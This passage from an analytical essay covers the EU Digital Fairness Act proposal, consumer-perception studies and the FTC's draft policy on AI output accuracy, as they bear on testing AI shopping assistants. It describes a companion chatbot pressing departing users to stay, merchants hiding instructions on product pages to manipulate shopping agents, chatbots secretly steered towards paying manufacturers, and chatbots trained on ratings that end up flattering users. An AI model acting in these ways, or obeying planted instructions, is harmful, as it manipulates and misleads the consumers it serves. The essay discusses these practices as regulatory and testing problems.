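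The proposal keeps the general clause, the provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist, which would grow to 52 entries by Jones Day's count. It would also add to the text some interpretations that have developed since 2005. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. The man who stayed an extra hour with his companion chatbot would then have made a transactional decision, even if he paid nothing for the hour.

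Another change concerns vulnerable consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes new wording that adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The clause would cover the bereaved customer who asked about a tent, if his grief was that serious.

Article 10, the first of the new digital rules, addresses dark patterns. It would bar traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate people, or to materially distort their economic decisions in some other way. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar ban already in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers.

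A developer who copied only that definition would gain very little, because "do not deceive or manipulate" is where the difficulty started. The more useful part is a list of ten patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare* gives all ten from a draft that Euronews saw shortly before publication. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes most of the same patterns in the published text, with small differences in wording. They vary a lot in how much judgement they still require:

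| Pattern | What a tester can look up | What the tester still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately hard to cancel compared with signing up | The number of steps for each | How many extra steps are disproportionate |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | Where the terms appear | How prominent they need to be |
| Falsely suggesting that there is no alternative | Whether there is one | Whether the wording suggests otherwise |
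| False or unqualified claims about availability or popularity | Stock and sales records | Which qualification is needed |
| Repeated low-stock warnings during checkout | The number of warnings | When repetition becomes excessive |
| Preselected options that add products or quantities | The default settings | Very little |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | The text of the option | When a choice of words shames the customer |
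| Repeatedly pressing people to change a choice they have made | The number of requests after the choice | How many are too many |
| Confusing double negatives | The sentence | Whether it confuses people |
| Fake notifications that someone has contacted the user | The message records | Very little |

The companion app that asks departing subscribers whether it did something wrong could easily fall under the eighth pattern if it keeps asking. An authority would not have to prove that anyone stayed as a result. Asking once would probably be allowed, but it is unclear from the list whether asking twice would be.

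The Commission could add to or change these ten patterns by delegated act, which updates parts of a law without the legislature passing a new one. It could then respond when traders invent new tricks. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban is an "essential element" of the law, which only the legislature may change.

### AI agents, companions and personal data

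William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains the rules for software agents that conclude contracts on a consumer's behalf. On first use, the consumer would choose to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a maximum price) or none, and could change this choice at any time. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose.

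This is far easier to test than an instruction to act in the customer's interest. A tester can look up which manufacturers pay the provider and check whether the agent asked before buying from them. But a shop always has an interest in selling its own products, so on William Fry's reading, its assistant might never be allowed to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

William Fry also points out that Article 10 protects consumers from manipulative interfaces but does not mention merchants who hide instructions on a product page to manipulate the agent. Whether the general rules would help depends on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's. National law would also decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction and orders the wrong product.

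Traders would have to let consumers turn off certain features in products likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use. These include simulated personal relationships that encourage people to keep interacting, and the recitals mention AI companions and general chatbots. The sad farewell would therefore remain lawful under this article as long as users could disable it. That protects users who have noticed the problem and want it to stop, but does less for those who are attached to the character and don't look for the setting.

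The limits on personalisation are fairly narrow. Traders could not use profiling to aim advertisements at someone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor, or use sensitive data such as health information for this purpose. William Fry notes that the recitals extend these restrictions to product recommendations made in natural language. Personalised prices would be unlawful if they were likely to harm people whom the trader knows to be minors or otherwise vulnerable, but traders would not have to collect more data to find out whether people are. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities was preferred in the impact assessment, but Article 12 leaves it out.

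### Enforcement and reactions

A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large cases itself. According to the National Law Review's summary, it would cover only practices that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt. The Commission could demand explanations of algorithms, make test purchases and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. This enforcement role is an important reason for choosing a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

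Supporters mostly cite the scale of the problem. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports Commission figures that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics, which cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. Mediafax reports that the impact assessment estimates an annual benefit of €13.7 billion, including the value of time saved, against €678 million in recurring costs for companies. The benefit figure depends on estimates of what people would have done without the tactics and on how well the rules work. In March 2026, more than 200 civil society organisations urged the Commission to be ambitious, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 200 civil society groups urge Commission in open letter* (2026).

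The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued before the proposal that a new act would "merely duplicate existing regulations". It said that consumer law already bans false urgency and subscription traps, and that its general principles adapt without constant revision. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made much the same argument. They were probably right that the general clause could reach many of the ten patterns. But an authority using the general clause has to show how each practice affects the average consumer, which it doesn't have to do for a blacklisted practice. Repeating that proof for each trader seems wasteful when the practice is as common and simple as a false stock warning.

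Some researchers wanted nearly the opposite of what industry wanted. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on hostile and unfair design, to address "the root cause rather than isolated symptoms". A separate recommendation would replace "professional diligence" in the general clause with "digital professional diligence". Both changes could cover tricks that nobody has listed yet, but they would also add more open-ended phrases to the law, and traders would have to wait for guidance and rulings to learn what those phrases meant.

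Since publication, critics have focused on the details. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the list but object that it covers only digital practices, although traders also invent new tricks in shops. Ströbele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the rules could turn into another cookie banner. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed 12 months between entry into force and application is a short time to redesign so many websites and apps.

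All of this could change. In early December 2026 the proposed Digital Fairness Act still had to pass through the European Parliament and the Council, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and Jones Day reports that there is no timeline.

### Borrowing the examples

The definition is the easiest part of a legal standard to copy, but the examples contain most of the detail needed to apply it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) complained that EU laws confuse businesses by describing dark patterns with different verbs, including "coerce", "subvert" and "materially distort". For an AI developer, choosing between "manipulate" and "subvert" may make no difference to how testers mark a reply. An example of a reply that fails, with the reason and a corrected version, would help testers much more.

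For the shop's assistant, one entry might start with the original answer about the jacket and explain that the customer asked about staying dry. The corrected version would mention the unsealed seams. The entry should also include a similar reply that passes, such as one that leaves out the seams when a customer asks only which colours are available. Without that example, a system trained on the entry might learn to mention seams in every conversation about a jacket.

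Examples of acceptable conduct are harder to find in the law than examples of violations. Agencies announce the companies they accuse but seldom name those they decide to leave alone. A collection of examples drawn only from consent orders would therefore make an assistant too cautious and leave testers with no cases of permitted conduct. Guidance such as the Green Guides is valuable partly because it includes claims that sellers are allowed to make. Dismissed complaints, such as the FTC's case about Alaskan craft goods, can also help, although an agency may drop a case because the evidence was poor rather than because the conduct was acceptable.

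The developer should record where each example came from, because the sources deserve different weight. A court rules on a disputed advertisement after hearing both sides, but no court has ruled on the allegations in a settled complaint. An entry from the Digital Fairness Act proposal might be dropped from the final law. The developer may still adopt it because it is a good rule, but shouldn't describe it to testers as a legal requirement.

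No list of examples will cover everything an assistant might write. A system that has learned to avoid "only one left" might tell customers that a jacket "tends to go quickly" when the warehouse is full of them. The UCPD deals with this by applying a general clause to practices its blacklist doesn't cover, and a specification can do the same. Testers can settle familiar cases quickly with the listed examples and use the general clause for the rest. When they agree that "tends to go quickly" misled customers about the stock, the developer can add it to the examples so that the next tester doesn't have to argue about it.

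## How consistently the tests are applied

A collection of examples spares the next tester from arguing a question again only if testers apply it in roughly the same way. Suppose three testers each mark the original reply about the jacket "not misleading", but for incompatible reasons. The first thinks the assistant promised only waterproof fabric. The second thinks it promised a dry week, but that anyone planning to walk in Scottish rain should check the product page. The third thinks the reply misled customers who had no reason to check, but that they would have bought the jacket anyway.

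They disagree about what the message conveys, what can be expected of the audience and whether the effect matters, as courts and agencies have. An FTC judge and the commissioners disagreed about which claims Kraft's class photograph ad made. The Budapest court thought Mr Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere, but the Court of Justice considered that irrelevant. In *Basic*, three levels of court used three different tests to decide whether merger talks were material.

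These examples don't show how common such disagreement is. Researchers could measure it directly by giving the same advertisements to many judges or regulators and counting how often their verdicts match, but published studies of this kind are hard to find. Research on what ordinary people consider misleading is also at an early stage. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025) surveyed people about three familiar contracting scenarios and was still proposing a research agenda for the subject. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns related questions, such as whether courts correctly predict what shoppers believe.

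### Real shoppers and the average consumer

Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, compared the EU's average consumer with 250 Europeans recruited through an online work platform. He showed them labels modelled on seven Court of Justice cases and asked what they believed about the products. An eighth scenario tested an official position on country-of-origin labels. These are some of the results:

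| Label | The Court's view | What respondents believed |
|---|---|---|
| "All natural" jam with a gelling agent in the ingredients | Not misleading, because shoppers check the list | Chemical additives were about equally likely with and without the claim (4.93 and 4.99 out of 7 for the two jams) |
| Cosmetic called "Clinique" | The name does not suggest medical effects | 56% leaned towards thinking it had them |
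| Béarnaise sauce that departs from the traditional recipe | Shoppers check the ingredients | Eggs were fairly likely (5 out of 7), although the list they saw included none |
| Tea with pictures of fruit | Can mislead despite an accurate list | Fruit was more likely than in a plainer packet (5.41 against 4.77 out of 7) |
| "Low sodium" mineral water | Can mislead even if true | 52% thought it healthier than a water without the claim |

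Davola concludes that the rulings generally match how most consumers behave, but that the Court's reasons often don't. The first conclusion is generous, since the Clinique and béarnaise results contradict what the Court assumed. The second is more convincing. The "all natural" claim barely changed what people expected in the jam, as the ruling would suggest, but there was little sign that they had read the ingredients carefully.

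People's accounts of their own habits were a poor guide. Three-quarters of the respondents said they always or often read labels, and nobody said they never did. Yet many expected the sauce to contain eggs even when they had in front of them an ingredient list that included no eggs. A developer who wants to know whether a product sheet corrects a misleading reply should therefore show customers both and ask what they believe, rather than ask whether they would read the sheet.

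The experiment also shows that regulators can read a meaning into a label that most people don't. A German food authority had objected to eggs sold as "six-grain" because the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. It thought buyers would assume the hens ate nothing else. But 62% of Davola's respondents expected the feed to contain oilseed meal, and 59% expected animal protein.

The survey's respondents were 79% male, with an average age of 28, and they weren't spending their own money. A question about income in 2017 suggests that their answers were collected several years before the paper was published. The survey is better evidence of what the labels conveyed than of how carefully shoppers ought to read them, because the average consumer test isn't statistical.

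### The jam and the tea

The jam ruling, known as *Darbo*, and the later *Teekanne* ruling on tea both concerned products with an accurate list of ingredients, but the Court relied on the list only in *Darbo*. Davola describes *Teekanne* as a departure from *Darbo*.

A lawyer could reconcile the two rulings, because the tea packet showed specific ingredients that the tea did not contain, whereas the jam carried a vaguer claim and contained something that a strict reader might not call natural. Even so, a trader would draw different conclusions from them about how much a correct ingredient list on the back can excuse on the front.

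The difference is in what can be expected of the audience. In *The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards*, Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues (2025) bring together the Court's assumptions about what the average consumer knows, can do and takes the trouble to do. They suggest "effort" as a non-technical way to bring behavioural findings into existing case law. It takes effort to turn a packet round and believe the small print over the picture, and the Court seems to have expected more effort from the jam buyer.

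National courts can add further differences, because the Court of Justice often leaves them to decide whether a particular practice misleads. Davola acknowledges that his comparison leaves out national decisions, although these supply much of the detail of the average-consumer test. Hinrichs and De Hert note that, since *Compass Banca*, national judges may also have to take cognitive biases into account.

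A developer can reduce this kind of disagreement by specifying how much effort testers should assume the customer makes. For the shopping assistant, the instruction might be "Assume that the customer reads the whole reply once and doesn't open any links." Some testers will think this is too lenient towards careless customers, but they can all apply it.

### Lawyers and other people

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, gave 57 laypeople and 57 people with legal training the same story. William buys a car, and the salesperson offers him a payment plan advertised as "No Fee Financing". He signs the contract without reading it. The contract states that he will pay a $2.99 fee with every instalment, and he would have refused the plan had he known. The story is based on a case the FTC settled in 2015, in which the company refunded $1.5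 million and waived another $1 million in fees.

| Statement | Laypeople who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to require him to pay | 32% | 21% |

The groups differed significantly on the first two statements but not on fairness. The story included the false promise and William's reason for signing, so there was little room to disagree about what the salesperson conveyed or whether it mattered. The dispute was mostly about the legal effect of William's signature on a contract he hadn't read.

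The people with legal training were almost evenly divided about whether a court would require William to pay, which is surprising for a case that the FTC had considered worth pursuing. However, 61% of them were still students, and they weren't asked whether the company had broken the ban on deceptive practices, so the result doesn't show that half of lawyers would have rejected the FTC's complaint.

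The laypeople's answers depended heavily on the question, which matters to anyone who hires people to label AI output. Most thought that William had consented, but only a third thought it fair to charge him. If they had been labelling an AI sales assistant's conversations, a developer could have reversed the majority label by asking about fairness instead of consent.

Instructions help to some extent. In a later experiment in the same paper, telling people about consumer protection laws changed their view of such contracts, but many still treated the written terms as final. A developer should therefore check that labellers can apply the instructions to a few test cases before relying on their verdicts.

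### What people call reasonable

Much of the disagreement about audiences depends on the word "reasonable". Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, asked 2,351 people in ten countries to estimate 33 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord gives before entering for repairs. Each person estimated either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount. The study repeated a United States experiment from Tobia (2018), *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*. In that experiment, people thought the average person watched four hours of television a day, that two hours was ideal and that three was reasonable.

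The same pattern appeared in nine of the ten countries, where the median "reasonable" answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for 85% to 100% of the questions. India was the exception, at 30%, which is no better than chance. The Indian answers were unusual in other ways too. For example, the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the average one.

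People in different countries seem to decide what is "reasonable" in a similar way, by combining what others do with what they ought to do, but their numbers differ. For example, a doctor could reasonably be 15 minutes late in the Brazilian sample and five in the Lithuanian one. The researchers warn against treating such gaps as differences in national attitudes, because they recruited people differently in each country.

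The study was about quantities, not misleading messages, and medians don't show disagreement within each country. But it suggests why two sensible testers could disagree about the jacket. If one thinks shop assistants usually mention unsealed seams and the other thinks they seldom do, they will arrive at different standards even if they share the same ideal.

Training can produce agreement, but not necessarily on the right answer. Tobia and colleagues describe research in which laypeople judged negligence without considering whether a safety precaution was worth its cost. In a small class of law and economics students given the same materials, nearly all judged by cost and benefit alone. High agreement among trained labellers may likewise show only that they learned what the developer taught them, so the developer still has to compare their labels with what customers understand.

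Knowing the outcome also affects verdicts. In an experiment summarised by Tobia and colleagues, 24% of mock jurors found a therapist negligent when told that a patient had become violent, compared with 6% when told that no violence had occurred and 9% when told nothing about the outcome. Testers who have read a complaint from a soaked walker will probably judge the assistant's reply more harshly than testers who haven't. Testers should judge the reply without seeing the complaint, since the assistant wrote it without knowing how the walk would turn out.

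### Do court cases exaggerate the ambiguity?

Someone who reads only appeal rulings will probably overestimate how ambiguous the tests are, because the cases that reach a higher court are disproportionately those in which both sides thought they could win. A trader whose advertisement is clearly false has good reason to withdraw it or settle the case, and people rarely sue over clearly honest advertisements.

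Court judgments can make the tests seem less consistently applied than they are. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 complaints, of which 900 are clear and 100 are difficult. Two officials agree on 98% of the clear cases and 60% of the difficult ones, which is 942 cases in total, or about 94%. If only the difficult cases go to court, a scholar who studies the judgments will see 60% agreement.

The objection is a good reason not to infer from *Darbo* and *Teekanne* that the tests usually give unpredictable results. It also applies to Davola's experiment, because he took his labels from litigated cases. It applies less to the story about William, which came from a settled case.

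But some of the cases that never arise are unclear. In the published version of their paper, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers report that fine print discourages deceived customers from suing, complaining or warning others, because the customers assume that the contract binds them. A lawyer might think a customer has a strong claim even though she blames her own carelessness. Lawyers and customers would therefore judge some of the missing cases differently, and a count of complaints would miss them.

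The developer of an AI system can avoid much of this selection by having testers judge a random sample of conversations. A set of difficult replies is still useful for improving the instructions, but the developer should report agreement on the two sets separately. Otherwise, adding more easy replies would make the specification look clearer even though its wording had not changed.

### Scoring a checker when people disagree

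Disagreement among testers limits how closely an automatic checker can match their verdicts. Suppose testers judge 100 replies. On 60 of them, 95% of testers would give the same verdict, and on the other 40 only 60% would. A checker that always gave the majority's verdict would match a randomly chosen tester 81% of the time (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%). No checker could do better on average, so a score of 80% would be excellent. A score of 95% against one person's labels might mean the checker had learned that person's habits.

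Using the majority's verdict as the correct label raises the highest possible score to 100%, but makes the labels seem more certain than they are. If 60% of all testers would call a reply misleading, a randomly chosen panel of five will reach the opposite verdict by majority about 32% of the time. A developer who hires a new panel could see the checker's score drop even though neither the checker nor the replies have changed.

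It is better to record that six in ten testers considered the reply misleading than to record only "misleading". The developer can then require high accuracy from the checker where testers agree and, where they don't, compare its estimated probability that a reply is misleading with the share of testers who thought so. The testers' reasons should also be recorded, because without them the three who approved the jacket reply would appear to agree completely.

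A court has to decide whether a disputed advertisement was misleading, but a developer can often avoid making that decision about an assistant's reply. If testers split six to four over whether a reply about a jacket was misleading, the assistant can mention the jacket's unsealed seams next time.

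## What happened when the tests were applied to AI output

If testers disagree about an AI system's reply, its developer can rewrite the reply, but a consumer authority has to decide whether it broke the law. Authorities have little experience of judging machine-written text in this way. The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what companies say about their products. Its case against Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, was about the company's own sales claims. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the consumer protection lawyer Anthony DiResta explains that the agency still pursues companies for deceptive claims about what their AI products can do.

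The deception test easily covers a seller's claims about its AI product. If a seller advertises software that can replace a sales team, and the software can't hold a conversation, the FTC can treat the claim like one about any other product. The test is harder to apply to statements the software itself makes, because the company didn't write them and may never see them, and they may have nothing to do with a sale. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the agency's earlier work on product claims with its draft policy statement of 1 July 2026, which deals with AI outputs.

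### An implied promise of accuracy

In an order of 11 December 2025, the president told the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency had 90 days, until March 2026, but didn't release the draft until July. After the comment period closed, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the FTC had given no date for a final version, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case even with a final version.

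In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC begins by claiming that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Part of its evidence comes from the companies' own marketing, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out. The FTC adds that consumers rely on this promise, and claims that they accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

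Under the FTC's theory, a company breaks the promise if it secretly steers its system towards another goal. The agency's example is a developer who trains a model to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions, in order to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". The company's reason doesn't matter, so it can deceive users even if it is only trying to comply with a state law.

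The theory doesn't cover hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake. Footnote 46 of the draft distinguishes between errors caused by the limits of the technology and steering that a company designs. This exclusion follows from the wording of the alleged promise, which is about what the system aims for. A chatbot can aim for the best answer and still get it wrong. The deception test doesn't require intent, and excluding hallucinations doesn't add that requirement.

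The FTC accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by describing its model's aims truthfully. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* explains that the agency wants companies to disclose any "hidden agenda" clearly and completely, even one that another law requires.

The FTC argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides, or "preempts", the state law. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives". Colorado had already repealed and replaced that act, according to IAPP.

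### Mistakes that all favour one side

The FTC's examples are mostly about ideology, but its theory works best when the hidden goal is money. Suppose two general-purpose chatbots compare camping tents, each gets five comparisons in 100 wrong, and both display the notice "AI can make mistakes". The first chatbot's mistakes favour no particular manufacturer. The second chatbot's developer has secretly trained it to favour a manufacturer that pays, and all its mistakes benefit that manufacturer.

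The notice is true of both chatbots, but it gives users of the second no reason to suspect that its mistakes all favour one company. Asking the same question again may expose a random mistake, but the steered chatbot would probably repeat its answer. People would probably expect a chatbot that compares tents to disclose such payments, as search engines must.

The think tank FDD notes in its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people use AI systems for financial, legal and medical questions, and concludes that the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection issue. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agrees with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models.

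The 90% figure is weak evidence of what users think the company promised, because people may leave an answer unchecked when it concerns something minor, such as a pasta recipe, or when the chatbot has usually been right. It is better evidence that warnings don't work, since providers tell users to check outputs and users mostly don't. That is also a problem for the FTC's own remedy, because users who ignore a warning about mistakes may also ignore a sentence about the model's aims. The FTC would then have to decide whether a disclosure that users ignore is enough.

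### What the companies said

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that often warns against excessive regulation, denies that companies made any such promise. It found warnings in the published terms and policies of all six providers it reviewed. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. Grok's terms include a warning against treating its outputs as the truth, and Google tells people not to use Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. The providers make grander claims elsewhere, such as the description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", but ICLE thinks a court might dismiss that as puffery.

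The dispute is over what the companies represented and what a reasonable consumer would expect as a result, which are the first two parts of the deception test. ICLE is persuasive about a promise of perfect accuracy, but the FTC alleged a narrower one. A system that aims for the best output "given technological and resource constraints" will still make mistakes, so warnings about mistakes don't contradict the alleged promise. ICLE quotes no warning that the system may be pursuing some other goal.

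Another weakness is that many of these warnings are in terms of service, which people often don't read. ICLE concedes that terms of service can't always cure a deceptive claim. It wants the FTC to explain when a provider's claims would be deceptive despite express warnings. This is a fair request, since the answer would determine what companies have to write.

ICLE's more convincing point is that the FTC should examine what each provider says before deciding what its users expect. A company that advertises a witty companion has promised something different from one that advertises a research assistant. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, similarly argues that the implied-promise theory departs from the 1983 Deception Statement. The FTC could support the theory with a survey that shows people a chatbot's advertisements and home page and asks what they think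 the chatbot is trying to do. If most answered "give me the right answer", the theory would be much easier to defend than it is with a few marketing quotations.

The third part of the test is materiality. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, stresses that the FTC must still show a material misrepresentation. Materiality would be easy to show for the paid tent comparison, because hardly anyone who knew about the payment would trust the recommendation as much. It would be harder to show for a slight ideological slant. If a chatbot described a nineteenth-century tariff dispute a little too favourably to one side, a user who learned of this might keep her subscription and use the chatbot as before. Since the alleged promise is partly implied, the FTC would probably need evidence that the slant was material, unless the companies had intended the implication.

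### Accuracy compared with what?

Showing that a company steered its system away from accuracy requires knowing what the accurate output would have been. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* that this can be known for some AI systems but not for language models as a whole. A system that detects disease in medical images can be accurate because doctors have labelled the images. Accuracy is less clear for a system that evaluates job applications. A chatbot can get individual facts right or wrong, but the three groups consider it meaningless to call the model's overall behaviour "accurate", as it would be for a search engine.

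They also reject the idea of an original model that developers then distort. A language model first learns statistical patterns from text, but it isn't yet suitable for many useful tasks. Developers then train it further to answer questions and take turns in a conversation, often by having people rate its answers. Every useful chatbot therefore reflects somebody's choices. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) raises much the same objection.

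The argument that no model is neutral works well against a general duty of accuracy, but it doesn't make every choice equally innocent. An editor has to choose which restaurants to review, but a newspaper can still deceive readers by selling the reviews. Likewise, the tent chatbot's developer had to make thousands of choices, but it also accepted a payment that users would want to know about. The FTC can prove its case with evidence of the payment and its effect on the comparisons, without needing a neutral model.

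The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose an AI system screens applicants for a warehouse job, and its training data come from a firm whose managers routinely underrated women. If women score lower than their work deserves, correcting the scores makes the system more accurate. Raising one group's scores regardless of performance could make it less accurate. A developer with reliable performance records can measure whether a correction made the system more or less accurate. No such records exist for a question such as which historical injustice mattered most, so a developer can't measure the effect of a correction there.

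Even where the facts are clear, it is hard to distinguish steering from an honest mistake. PYMNTS notes that AI systems already give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test for telling deliberate errors from accidental ones. Some cases are in between, as when a developer deliberately trains a chatbot to earn high user ratings and unintentionally produces one that flatters people. The draft's distinction between design and technical limitation doesn't settle this case, although the effect on users could be the same as if the developer had planned it.

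### Free speech and state law

Two other objections have little to do with the elements of deception. If they are right, the FTC could lose a case even when a message misleads reasonable consumers about something important.

The first is that the US Constitution protects AI outputs as speech. Both ICLE and the three groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. AI developers similarly decide what their models read and how they respond, and users have their own right to receive the answers. ICLE adds that even false speech is usually protected outside commercial settings. In 2012 the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal.

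Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF illustrate the danger with newspapers. If the FTC announced that newspapers implicitly promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer, most people would call that censorship. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* reports a related real case, in which the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news could deceive users. The three groups add that a future FTC could use the same power against what it considered false answers about climate science or vaccines.

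The comparison is a strong argument against policing slant, but a much weaker one against policing hidden payments, since the FTC has challenged advertisements disguised as news for decades. The speech objection also depends on whether the agency challenges the sales claim or the chatbot's answers. ICLE accepts that the FTC can act against false marketing, which has less protection than other speech. The FTC says its theory is about marketing, because the deception lies in the implied promise. But to prove that an ideological aim made the promise false, it would often have to read the chatbot's answers and judge which ones were distorted, and the speech objection would then fully apply.

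This objection doesn't apply to an AI developer writing a specification for its own system, because the constitutional rule restricts only the government. A developer may forbid its chatbot from slanting answers about tariffs even if the FTC may not impose the same ban.

The second objection concerns preemption. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress could displace state AI laws, that Congress has tried and failed, and that an agency can't do it with a policy statement. EPIC also thinks the FTC has the relationship between state law and deception backwards, because a company that breaks a state consumer protection law is more likely to be deceiving people than one that obeys it.

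ICLE agrees with the FTC that a uniform national policy might be better, but finds no basis for preemption in the FTC Act. Courts usually find a conflict when a company can't obey both federal and state law, as when federal rules prevented generic drug makers from making label changes that state law required. ICLE knows of no state AI law that puts a company in this position.

Sayyed finds the most damaging problem in the draft itself. If disclosure can avert deception, a company can follow a state law that affects its outputs, tell its users, and comply with both that law and the federal ban on deception. The two would conflict only if the state also forbade the disclosure. The FTC takes a more modest position in a separate August 2026 policy statement on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage one group, even unintentionally), stating that it "does not preempt federal, state, or local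 laws".

### DeepSeek and unintended errors

In 2025 the Italian competition authority, which had fined Compass Banca over its insurance sales, opened a case about whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, adequately warned users that its chatbot could hallucinate. The case concerned honest mistakes, which the FTC's draft leaves out, so the authority didn't have to suspect a hidden agenda.

The UCPD's rules on omissions make this approach fairly natural. A user deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for tax advice would probably want to know that it sometimes invents tax rules. If she learns this only from the terms of service, an authority can argue that she learned it too late, whatever the company intended.

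DeepSeek is also one of the six providers whose warnings ICLE cites. According to ICLE, its terms state that outputs "may contain errors or omissions and are for your reference only". ICLE treats this as evidence that a reasonable consumer would not expect accuracy. It is mainly interested in whether the company promised accuracy, while the Italian case was mainly about whether the company's warnings were adequate and reached users in a useful form. The two positions don't necessarily contradict each other, since ICLE was writing in 2026 and DeepSeek may have changed its wording by then.

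The Italian case is limited evidence of what the UCPD requires, because an authority can open a case on suspicion alone. But it shows that at least one authority considered the risk of hallucination important enough to investigate how a provider disclosed it. A developer who read only the American draft might conclude that hallucinations are a purely technical matter.

### A tool for other people's deception

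AI output can also deceive people who never used the system. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews, and the FTC obtained an order against the company on the theory that the tool helped others deceive. The agency set the order aside in December 2025. DiResta presents this as a key example of the agency's move away from theories that may burden AI innovation. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, modify or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

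The FTC reached opposite conclusions about the same tool under Section 5, even though Congress had not rewritten the section in the meantime. This should make a developer cautious about treating any single FTC order as a settled reading of the law.

A review generator makes it easy to produce hundreds of false reviews, and readers can't tell they are false. But a customer who likes the jacket she bought may just want help with the wording. The same text would be an honest review if she posted it and a fake one if the shop did, so testers can't classify it without knowing who asked for it and why. A specification can cover the easiest cases by telling the assistant to refuse when the user reveals that the reviewer never bought the product, and never to invent details of the reviewer's experience. The second instruction would also help honest users, because an invented remark about how the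 jacket performed in a storm would make even a real customer's review false.

### Four cases and three readings

The table below applies each approach to the same facts to make the disagreements clearer. The entries for ICLE and the Italian authority are inferences from their positions, since neither ruled on these cases.

| What happened | FTC draft | ICLE | Italian concern in the DeepSeek case |
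|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents a fact, and the provider gave no warning | Outside the theory of steering | Deceptive only if the provider made a misleading claim about accuracy | Clearly relevant |
| The chatbot invents a fact, and only the terms of service mention errors | Outside the theory of steering | Probably not deceptive | Depends on whether the warning was clear and timely |
| The provider secretly steers answers and warns only of errors | Likely to deceive | Not deceptive without a concrete promise that the steering breaks | Not the subject of the case |
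| The provider steers answers and clearly tells users how | May avoid deception | Probably not deceptive | Not the subject of the case |

Conduct outside the theory can still be unlawful. If a company advertised that its chatbot never hallucinates, for example, the FTC could sue it over an ordinary false claim.

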